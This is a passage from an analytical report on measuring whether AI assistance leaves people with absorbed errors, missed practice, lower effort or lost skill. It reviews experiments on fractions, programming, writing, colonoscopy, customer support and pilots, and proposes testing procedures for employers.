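Corbett and Tangen's experiment on psychological misconceptions combined the first and last of these, although it concerned false beliefs rather than opinions. The textbook passage had a lasting effect even though it never named the misconception. The reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues implies that, relative to the neutral dialogue, the passage lowered belief by about 27 points at first and 13 points after two months. The corrective AI dialogue lowered it by only about 10 points more at first and 8 points more after two months.

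Because a page of text with no AI produced much of the effect, learning or persuasion is a more plausible explanation than anchoring on the AI's answers. The AI was also right in this case, so its lasting influence did people good. If people still hold an AI's view months later, that shows dependence on what it said, but a tester needs to know whether the view is correct before calling it an error.

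### A procedure for detecting carry-over

The most reliable way to detect carry-over is to plant an error and look for it after the AI is gone. For the analyst's firm, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Choose an error that people seldom make alone.** The control students misclassified only 1% of the samples that were 40% dark, so there was little doubt where the error came from. If most analysts already overrate young companies, a match with the model is weak evidence. The test also needs equally hard cases on which the AI is right.
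2. **Plant the error in opposite directions.** One group of analysts practises with a model that overrates young companies and a second group with a model that underrates them. A third group practises without AI. If the first group's later forecasts for young companies are on average 3 points too high and the second group's are 1 point too low, the 4-point difference is carry-over. It can't be due to missed practice, because both groups missed the same amount.
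3. **Remove the AI and test old and new cases.** The old cases are companies that the analysts saw during practice, and the new ones are companies they have never seen.
4. **Score each type of error separately.** Each analyst should get one score per type, so that a person who gives 20 answers doesn't count as 20 people. For forecasts, the direction of the error matters as well as its size.
5. **Test again after a few weeks and a few months.** Each test should use fresh new cases, and the analysts should get no feedback on earlier ones. The group without AI has to take every test too, because its forecasts may also change.

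The errors should then show which explanation is most likely:

| Unaided test cases | Anchoring on remembered answers | Learned false rule | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases the AI got wrong | The AI's errors | The AI's errors | More errors of many kinds |
| New cases of the same type | No clear change | The AI's errors | More errors of many kinds |
| New, equally hard cases of a type the AI got right | No clear change | Little change | More errors of many kinds |

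The same person can show more than one pattern. An analyst who overrates young companies and has also become careless about old ones has probably both absorbed an error and lost skill. The first repeat test helps here too, because an error that disappears within weeks is more likely to come from a fresh memory or a slow return to careful work than from a settled rule.

A firm shouldn't plant errors in forecasts that clients will rely on, but it can use past companies under false names. It should tell the analysts what was wrong with the model, since otherwise they may keep making the error, but only after the last repeat test. Until then, it should keep them from using the planted rule in real work, which may limit how long the test can run.

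If that is impractical, the firm can run its real model on old accounts whose outcomes it knows to find where the model tends to go wrong. It can then check whether the analyst makes the same errors without the model, and whether colleagues who never used it avoid them. This is weaker evidence, because a language model is trained on human writing and may share errors that analysts already made. The analyst's earlier forecasts would help, since an error she was already making before she used the model can't have come from it.

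## Testing for loss of skill: lost ability, missed practice or less effort

If the analyst's unaided forecasts are worse than those of comparable colleagues, and her errors don't resemble the model's, her employer may conclude that she has lost skill. But a low unaided score after AI use can have any of four causes:

- Lost ability: she could once build a forecast from the accounts and no longer can.
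- Missed practice: she never learned how, because the model did the work (never-skilling).
- Less effort: she still can, but she gives up sooner or takes less care.
- The jolt of losing the tool: she can and is trying, but the model vanished halfway through a report and she needs time to find another way of working.

The right response depends on why an analyst does worse without the AI. Training won't help if the analyst is only bored, and a bonus won't help if they never learned the method. If the cause is the disruption of suddenly losing the AI, the problem will probably go away by itself.

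### Measurements that separate the four causes

A pretest, which people take unaided before they get the AI, shows whether they had any ability to lose. It has to be as hard as the later test, since otherwise a drop in scores may only mean that the later test was harder.

Unlike an ordinary control group, which practises by hand, a practice-matched group can isolate the effect of missed practice. Its members have no AI but do no more by hand than the AI users do. For example, they could spend the time reading reports that someone else has finished. If they later score as low as the AI users, missed practice is enough to explain the low score. It helps to run both control groups, because the difference between their scores shows how much the practice raised them, and missing practice can't lower scores by more than that.

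Skipped tasks are the most visible sign of low effort, but people can also answer carelessly. The tester should therefore offer a random half of each group a bonus for correct answers in the unaided test. If the gap between AI users and the control group is smaller among people offered the bonus, part of the gap was due to lower effort.

To detect a jolt, the tester can repeat the test a few days later without letting anyone practise in between. If the score is still low and there was no pretest, the speed of relearning can help show whether the person ever had the skill. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s that relearning a list he seemed to have forgotten took him less time than learning it had at first. An analyst who needs three reports to reach her colleagues' level probably had the skill before, whereas one who needs thirty, as a new graduate would, probably didn't.

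| Cause | Unaided score before AI use | People without AI who missed the same practice | Bonus for correct answers | Retest after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Higher than now | Also low, if disuse caused the loss | Little change | Still low, but recovers quickly with practice |
| Missed practice | Never high | Equally low | Little change | Still low, and improves at a beginner's pace |
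| Less effort | Higher than now | Score higher | Score rises, fewer skips | Low until motivation returns |
| Jolt | Higher than now | Score higher | Little change | Back to normal without practice |

### Three experiments with ten to fifteen minutes of AI use

Liu and colleagues measured both accuracy and skipping in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In each experiment, one group worked through practice problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and a control group worked without it. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so users could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone.

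The first experiment used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. On the final three, the people who had lost the assistant solved fewer than the control group (57% against 74%) and skipped more often (20% against 11%).

However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. This rule removed control participants who couldn't do fractions, while equally weak people in the AI group could copy the answers and stay in. The rule and a simple attention check together removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

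This could account for the whole gap. If the groups were equally able at the start, about 44 of the 185 remaining AI users would have been excluded if they had worked alone. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 must have solved 75%, about the same as the control group. If the 44 solved 20%, the others solved 69%, and the gap shrinks from 17 points to about 5.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the problem. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy fraction problems, and the researchers excluded only people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The AI users then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). The groups no longer differed significantly in how often they skipped problems.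 Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was similar, with AI users solving 78% and the control group 85%.

The third experiment tested reading. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test, and chose how the author of one text would respond to the other. After five practice questions, the AI users answered 76% of the final three correctly, compared with 89% for the control group.

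Liu and colleagues counted a skipped problem as a wrong answer, so some of each gap comes from people who didn't try. Dividing the share solved by the share attempted takes those skips out:

| Final problems | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control | Solved if attempted: AI group | Solved if attempted: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | 71% | 83% |
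| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | 79% | 83% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | 83% | 90% |

Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in reading and a third in the two fraction experiments. The rest could also come from low effort, because people who are tired of a task make careless attempts too. The researchers had told everyone that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so nobody lost money by giving up or guessing.

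Missed practice is a plausible cause of the remaining gap in fractions, which many adults haven't done for years. In the second experiment, the control group worked through 11 problems by hand and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while AI users could copy an answer and move on. One of the three final problems had appeared during practice, so people who had worked it out by hand had an advantage. Low effort explains the reading result better than missed practice does, since answering five questions will hardly make an adult a better reader, although it may teach the format.

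The jolt of suddenly losing the assistant is harder to rule out. In the last two experiments, the control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the final problems, so a change in screen layout can't explain the gaps. But that sidebar held only general reading tips or worked solutions that participants had already seen, and losing those is probably much less disruptive than losing an assistant that answers everything.

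*Designing Against Deskilling* gives a partial comparison, because its participants also practised fractions but knew in advance that the final test would be unaided. Those with an ordinary assistant scored 62%, and those without AI scored 65%. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5, so the result is compatible with the 6-point loss Liu and colleagues found. The assistant in this study also differed from theirs, because it gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked, and just 39% of its users ever asked. Even a clear difference between the two studies' results would therefore not show that warning participants about the unaided test had helped.

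### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI users how they had used the assistant. The losses were concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers:

| Group | People | Final problems solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Didn't use the assistant | 37 | 89% | 7% |
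| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't show that asking for answers caused the harm. In the third row, people who ignored the assistant practised by hand, just like the control group, yet they solved 12 points more. Using the AI can't explain that lead, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. People who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated from the start.

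The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but the pretest's three one-step problems are a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of willingness to work. Liu and colleagues also report that those who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, but this isn't evidence of lost ability either, because two of the three final problems took more than one step.

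In a randomised experiment reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback on AI use raised later unaided scores by five or six points. This supports the idea that how people use an AI matters, although the 95% interval just includes zero, and the feedback may also have made people try harder in the test. The same experiment gave some people more points for correct answers they reached without much help. They consulted the assistant less but did no better afterwards, so using an AI less often may not be enough to protect learning.

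### What so short an exposure can show about skill

These experiments show that a short session with an AI can make people do worse immediately afterwards, probably through some mixture of missed practice and lower effort. They provide almost no evidence about lost ability, because adults don't forget how to add fractions after a chatbot does it for them for ten minutes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, each use of AI could make the next one more tempting. But the effect could also wear off within an hour, and they acknowledge not testing how long it lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise concludes that the results don't establish durable skill loss. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people benefited from AI help and showed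 no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

Separate evidence suggests that motivation falls when people go back to working alone. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people on office tasks such as writing emails and performance reviews. According to Fortune (2025), people who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it reported an 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and a 20% rise in boredom. These are self-reported feelings rather than test scores, but a bored analyst may well do worse work than she is capable of.

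### Developers who didn't learn a new library

Missed practice is easiest to identify when nobody has the skill at the start. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

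The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the control group averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The difference of 0.74 standard deviations is large and statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group can't have lost any ability to use it. The control group had learned more. They had also run into more errors and fixed them by themselves, and their lead was largest on debugging questions, as we would expect if the AI group had missed practice. Low effort on the quiz would more likely have lowered scores by a similar amount on every type of question.

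Lower effort may still have played some part. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to finish the tasks as fast as they could, which rewarded copying. A bonus for correct quiz answers would have countered this. It would also have helped to add a third group that spent the time reading finished Trio code without AI. If that group scored about 50% too, missed practice alone would explain the AI group's low score.

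Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people asked conceptual questions, asked for explanations along with code, or followed up on generated code until they understood it. They averaged about 70%, much like the control group. Another twelve relied on the assistant to write or debug their code and averaged about 33%. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. It still suggests that some people can finish a task with AI and learn about as much as they would alone.

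A half-hour session can't show whether such gaps accumulate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform from the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The data come from students' ordinary work rather than an experiment, so the conclusion depends on comparing problems that AI could easily do for them with other problems, and unsupervised work with supervised work.

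### When people learn more with AI

Two randomised experiments with delayed tests found the opposite effect. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Some were allowed to use generative AI, and about two thirds of those did. A week later, 204 students returned to take a test and write another essay without aids. Better scores earned more tickets in a cash lottery, so students had a reason to try.

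Immediately after the learning session, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test. Cheating may explain up to a third of that lead. After a week the lead was still 5.1 points, on a control average of 49.5%. Their unaided essays were also better in two of five respects, namely style and relevance to the question. Graders' overall ratings were higher too, but not significantly so. (The analysis treats students as independent although each room had only one of the two conditions, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.)

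Both groups spent about the same time on the learning session, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The reading and searching were probably at least as good practice for the test as the writing they replaced. Contractor and Reyes warn that outside the laboratory, students may use AI to finish early and do something else.

The benefit seems to have depended on how students used the AI. Those who mostly had it write for them produced essays 0.54 standard deviations better than the control group's in the first session, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote alone a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations kept more of their gains, though the estimates are imprecise and these students chose that approach themselves.

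In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing and had them rewrite a clumsy cover letter. One group practised with an AI tool that instantly produced an improved version, a second practised alone, and a third didn't practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI, and again the next day.

People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations on the first test and 0.41 a day later. They had put in less effort, with about a quarter as many keystrokes. In a further experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI improved as much as people who practised with the tool, so they seem to have learned from a good example.

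Handing over the work to AI did no harm here because the practice it replaced, a few minutes of unaided rewriting, taught people nothing measurable. A day later, people who had practised alone wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, fixing errors by hand probably taught the control group a great deal.

How much writing improved is less certain. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, which may favour people who copied the tool's style. When human readers compared pairs of letters, they preferred letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

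Contractor and Reyes pooled their own estimates with 22 others from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, though results varied widely. Losses were more common where the AI could do the practice for the learner, as in Bastani and colleagues' GPT Base group, and gains where it acted as a coach.

### Heavy and light users

How much people use AI might matter as well as how they use it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied motivation, gave 132 people puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI help, then alone again. They earned points towards a bonus for correct answers and lost some of those points for asking the AI for help.

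The researchers matched each AI user with someone who performed similarly at the start but never asked for help. In the final phase, the 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. Their matches placed 5.0 correctly and took 78 seconds. The 36 light users did about as well as their own matches.

Low effort is a poor explanation for the heavy users' results, because people who have stopped caring usually hurry. The heavy users may have missed the practice that makes people faster, or needed time to get used to working alone again. They may also have been slower learners from the start, which would have led them to ask for more help. Matching people on one short phase of puzzles can't rule that out. The randomised comparisons gave weaker results. People whose AI revealed three positions at a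 time did about as well afterwards as people without AI. Those whose AI revealed only one did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 124 people that randomly varied the price of help. People offered cheap help asked for it about twice as often on average as people who faced a higher price, but usage varied so much that this difference might be due to chance. In the final phase, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for people who had faced a higher price.

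This is better evidence that easy access to AI slows later unaided work, because the researchers, not the participants, set the price. It still doesn't distinguish missed practice from the jolt of losing the AI, since the final phase followed soon after the AI phase. The study found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests had no detectable effect. Nobody was assigned to think longer, so the people who did may have been those who would have improved more anyway. Testers should still record how long people work before asking, because a count of requests doesn't capture this.

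### Which cause each study supports

| Study | Best-supported cause of a low unaided score | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | Missed practice and less effort, in unknown proportions | A bonus for correct answers and a practice-matched control group |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Less effort, perhaps with a jolt | A bonus for correct answers and a retest the next day |
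| Shen and Tamkin | Missed practice | A group that reads finished code without AI |
| Wu and colleagues, heavy users | Missed practice, a jolt or slower learners | Heavy or light use assigned at random |
| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Missed practice or a jolt | A retest a few days later |
| Contractor and Reyes | None, since AI users scored higher | A version in which students can stop early |
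| Lira and colleagues | None, since AI users scored higher | A task in which practising alone clearly helps |

None of these studies could have detected lost ability, because their participants were either learning something new or had used the AI for well under an hour. The analyst, by contrast, built forecasts by hand for years and then used a model for a year.

Her employer can still use the cheaper measurements. It can announce an unaided week in advance, let her write one report that doesn't count, and pay a bonus for accuracy on the next two, with the same terms for colleagues who never used the model. If she matches those colleagues, she doesn't need regular practice without AI. If she still falls short, the employer should check the reports she wrote before she started using the model, to see whether she ever matched them.

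## Measuring skill loss in experienced professionals

The analyst has probably lost skill if her old reports show that she once matched her colleagues, and she now falls short of them even after a warning, a practice report and a bonus. A short laboratory experiment can't reproduce deskilling in the strict sense, which requires people who already had the skill and enough time for it to fade.

Studies of trainees don't meet the first condition. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but these doctors had no established skill to lose.

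*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but cognitive skills such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly. Someone who works with AI every day still gets some practice, so her skills should fade more slowly. A tester should therefore expect to wait months rather than minutes to detect skill loss.

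### Four Polish endoscopy centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, an endoscopist, inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

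Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so they still did some colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with 648 from a similar period after it. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while people were getting used to the system.

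The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With AI, it was 25.3% (186 of 734 colonoscopies). The first interval below is the published one, and the other two follow from the published counts:

| Comparison | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided after AI arrived, minus unaided before | −6.0 | −10.5 to −1.6 |
| With AI, minus unaided before | −3.1 | −7.5 to 1.4 |
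| With AI, minus unaided in the same months | 3.0 | −1.5 to 7.5 |

The second row gives the coupled comparison needed for Zhao's rule, although these were routine colonoscopies rather than novel tasks. Endoscopists found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Going by the estimates alone, both unaided and coupled performance fell, which would count as deskilling under the rule.

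The fall in coupled performance could be due to chance, but we can't conclude that coupled performance held steady either, because the 90% interval for the change runs from −6.8 to 0.6 points. We could call this "no change" only with an equivalence margin of about 7 points, which is larger than the study's headline fall in unaided performance. The rule therefore gives no clear answer here.

The choice of baseline also affects how useful the AI looks. Allan Tucker, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), took the paper to indicate that AI still spots more cancers overall. The paper's figures with AI are for adenomas, not cancers, and they look better only when compared with unaided work from the same months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, because endoscopists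 in the unaided group may have used AI on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would have to check this trial by trial.

### Objections to the Polish result

The study's main weakness is that every centre got the AI within the same three weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the decline.

The workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they had less time or were more tired. The increase probably overstates the added workload, since some of the extra colonoscopies replaced screening the same centres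 would otherwise have done. Clearing a waiting list can also change which patients come in.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59 against 62), and more of them were men (45% against 38%). Adenomas are less common in younger people and more common in men, so the first difference would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after AI was introduced, or 31% lower when adjusted for age and sex.

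The researchers could only adjust for what they had on record, though. They had no recorded reason for 35% of the earlier colonoscopies and 40% of the later ones. Zhou also points out that they had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends looking while pulling the camera out. These data would have been especially useful because a shorter withdrawal would have suggested less effort.

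The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could easily be chance. At one centre it fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the overall fall shrinks to 4.5 points, with a 95% interval for the change of −9.5 to 0.6. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at centres that started with high rates. The published interval for the 6-point fall also treats all 1,443 colonoscopies as independent. If endoscopists' detection rates change by different amounts for individual reasons, the study has closer to 19 independent observations, one per endoscopist, much as the Turkish school experiment had closer to 44, one per classroom.

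Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience can lose skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue in their own defence that the skills of experienced endoscopists are unlikely to change much in so short a time, so the passage of time can't explain the fall. But this is an equally good argument against lost skill. The 734 colonoscopies with AI amount to only about 39 per endoscopist. People also rarely lose a skill they are still practising, and the endoscopists did nearly as many unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period as in the first.

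A change of habit is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. In the terms used for the analyst, these doctors would be making less effort rather than losing ability, and the remedy would be different.

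van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, propose a more favourable interpretation that they call skill reallocation. When AI reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may pay less attention to spotting and more to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. This would be a form of externalisation, but the Polish figures don't show the benefit it should bring, since detection with AI was no better than it had been without AI before. The endoscopists may have improved in ways that nobody measured.

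In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classifies the finding as a "signal", a label for results that rest on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That classification seems about right.

### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The trial was prospective but not randomised, since everyone went through the phases in the same order. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers recorded how often the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

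| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The first row is the better test of deskilling. The experienced group's rate was 1.1 points lower after the AI than before it, and the 95% interval calculated from the counts runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. This is evidence against a very large loss but not against a moderate one. These endoscopists also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool they mostly ignore.

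The less experienced endoscopists benefited from the AI, but the adjusted analysis found no lasting change after it was removed. Their average rate did stay higher than in the first phase, by more than half of the gain they had made with the AI, but nearly all of that difference came from a change in who did the colonoscopies. Some did very few in the last phase (one did only 14), and those who did the most tended to have higher rates from the start. If each person had kept their own rate from the first phase, the group's average would still have risen to 35.8%.

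This doesn't quite rule out harm. This group's last phase came well over a year after the first, and they might have improved over that time without AI. We can't tell without a comparison group that never used it.

Pedersen and colleagues also classify individuals as "deskilled" or "upskilled", and find three of each among the experienced endoscopists. These labels mean very little, because even if an endoscopist's true rate stays at 28%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that their results from two sets of 100 colonoscopies will differ by 6 points or more.

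### A Japanese hospital with AI in half its rooms

A hospital in Yokohama installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and its endoscopists worked both with and without it from 2021 to 2023. In *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, Misawa, Kudo and colleagues (2025) compared matched patients and reported that endoscopists found adenomas in 40.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 32.4% without.

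The full paper, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), tracks unaided skill with a running score that goes up whenever an endoscopist finds no adenoma and down whenever they find one. A lasting change in performance changes the score's slope. The paper divides endoscopists into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the AI arrived, and low detectors. It reports that high detectors got better at unaided colonoscopy over the three years, while low detectors showed no significant change.

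Regression to the mean can't explain the high detectors' improvement, because it would have lowered their detection rates. But it would have raised the low detectors' rates, so it could be hiding a small loss in that group.

The study can't show that AI caused the improvement, since nobody worked without AI for the whole period. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from any skill people gained by using it. The matching was also imperfect. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with it, which the researchers attribute mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

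### Why the colonoscopy studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may be chance. The Polish fall was 4.9 points larger than the fall among experienced Norwegians, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 11. (The comparison is rough, because one study counted adenomas and the other counted larger polyps.)

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists did their unaided colonoscopies in between days with AI, whereas the Norwegians did theirs after the AI had gone. If the fall in Poland was real, it may have been a temporary effect that wears off once people stop using AI. It would then not count as deskilling, although it would still be bad for patients examined on the days without AI.

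Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the endoscopists in Yokohama also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection didn't decline. A three-year trend might not show a dip in the first few months. Or perhaps the decline in Poland was due more to that winter's patients than to AI. To find out, researchers could test the same endoscopists while they are alternating and again several weeks after the AI has been removed, alongside a group that never had it.

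### When the customer-support AI went down

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the original source for the 5,172 customer support agents mentioned earlier, used software outages as its unaided test. The agents were free to edit or ignore the AI's suggested replies, but during outages they received no suggestions.

During unplanned outages of the AI, agents still resolved issues faster than they had before they got it. The gains were larger among agents who had used it for longer, and especially among those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is fairly strong evidence against a general loss of skill, since any disruption from suddenly losing the AI should have made the agents look worse.

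It is weaker evidence that the AI taught them anything. Agents who have used the AI for longer have usually also been in the job for longer, and new agents improve quickly anyway. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn.

NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* takes results from the AI outages as a sign that the system didn't deskill the workforce. That may be true on average but false for the experts. While the AI was working, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour, whereas the most skilled agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. The best agents also followed the AI's suggestions more over time. Deskilling concerns the experts, but the average outage result probably reflects the novices' learning, so a tester should report the experts' results separately.

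The type of help may also explain why these results look better than the Polish ones. The AI was trained on conversations by many agents, including the best, so a novice who read its suggestions all day saw hundreds of good examples. A box around a polyp shows an endoscopist where to look this time, but not how to search the bowel.

### Pilots' hand skills and thinking skills

A single score can also miss a loss that affects only part of a job. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation and recorded significant errors.

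The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which tells pilots how to move the controls) turned off. Yet on the arrival part of the flight, they did not make significantly more errors that way than with full automation. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when flying by hand with the flight director on, but only 2 of 32 with it off.

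The pilots had more trouble with the thinking than with flying by hand. None of them ever practised navigating with the older radio equipment instead of the flight computer. All but one could still tune it correctly, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude targets, by an average of 4,686 feet. Their average miss during the arrival in the hand-flying tests was under 1,000 feet. The larger error suggests that pilots lost track of what to do next, rather than that they handled the controls badly. They also had trouble recognising instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the system that normally warns of them.

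Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. This fits the idea that people keep a skill by following what the automation does, but pilots who are easily distracted may do worse on them anyway.

The experiment doesn't prove that any skill declined, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. All the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the older method of navigation, but we don't know how good they once were at it. But the pattern matches what Mengelkoch and colleagues found after four months without flying, which makes a real decline more likely.

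The Polish study has a similar split. Endoscopists reached the end of the bowel in about 99% of unaided colonoscopies both before and after they began using AI, so any skill they lost was in searching, the only part the AI helped with, and not in steering. A tester should therefore score the parts of the job that the AI has taken over separately from the rest. For the analyst, this might mean one score for building a spreadsheet and another for noticing that a figure in the accounts can't be right.

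### Outages, rotas and scheduled unaided work

Outages don't need to be arranged, and nobody can prepare for them. The employer should log when each one starts and ends, and how long after the failure each piece of work began, because results from the first hour may mostly reflect the shock of losing the AI. It should also count all the work due during the outage, not just the work people finished. Otherwise the results will look too good if people put off the hard tasks until the AI is back, as some of the students in South Korea did. A failure usually affects everyone at once, so fifty reports from one outage are much weaker evidence than fifty reports from ten outages.

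Scheduling when staff can use the AI allows more careful comparisons. Switching it on and off by date, as the Polish centres did, gives a fair estimate of how much it helps now. But this can't show how months of using the AI have affected people, because everyone has used it for months. To measure that, an employer can introduce the AI to different offices at different times, in random order, and measure unaided work in every office from the start. The offices still waiting for the AI then serve as the comparison group.

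Introducing AI at different times in different centres would have helped a great deal in Poland. Suppose two of the four centres had waited until the summer to start using it, and their detection rate had fallen from 28% to 24% over the same winter. About four points of the six-point fall would then have had nothing to do with AI.

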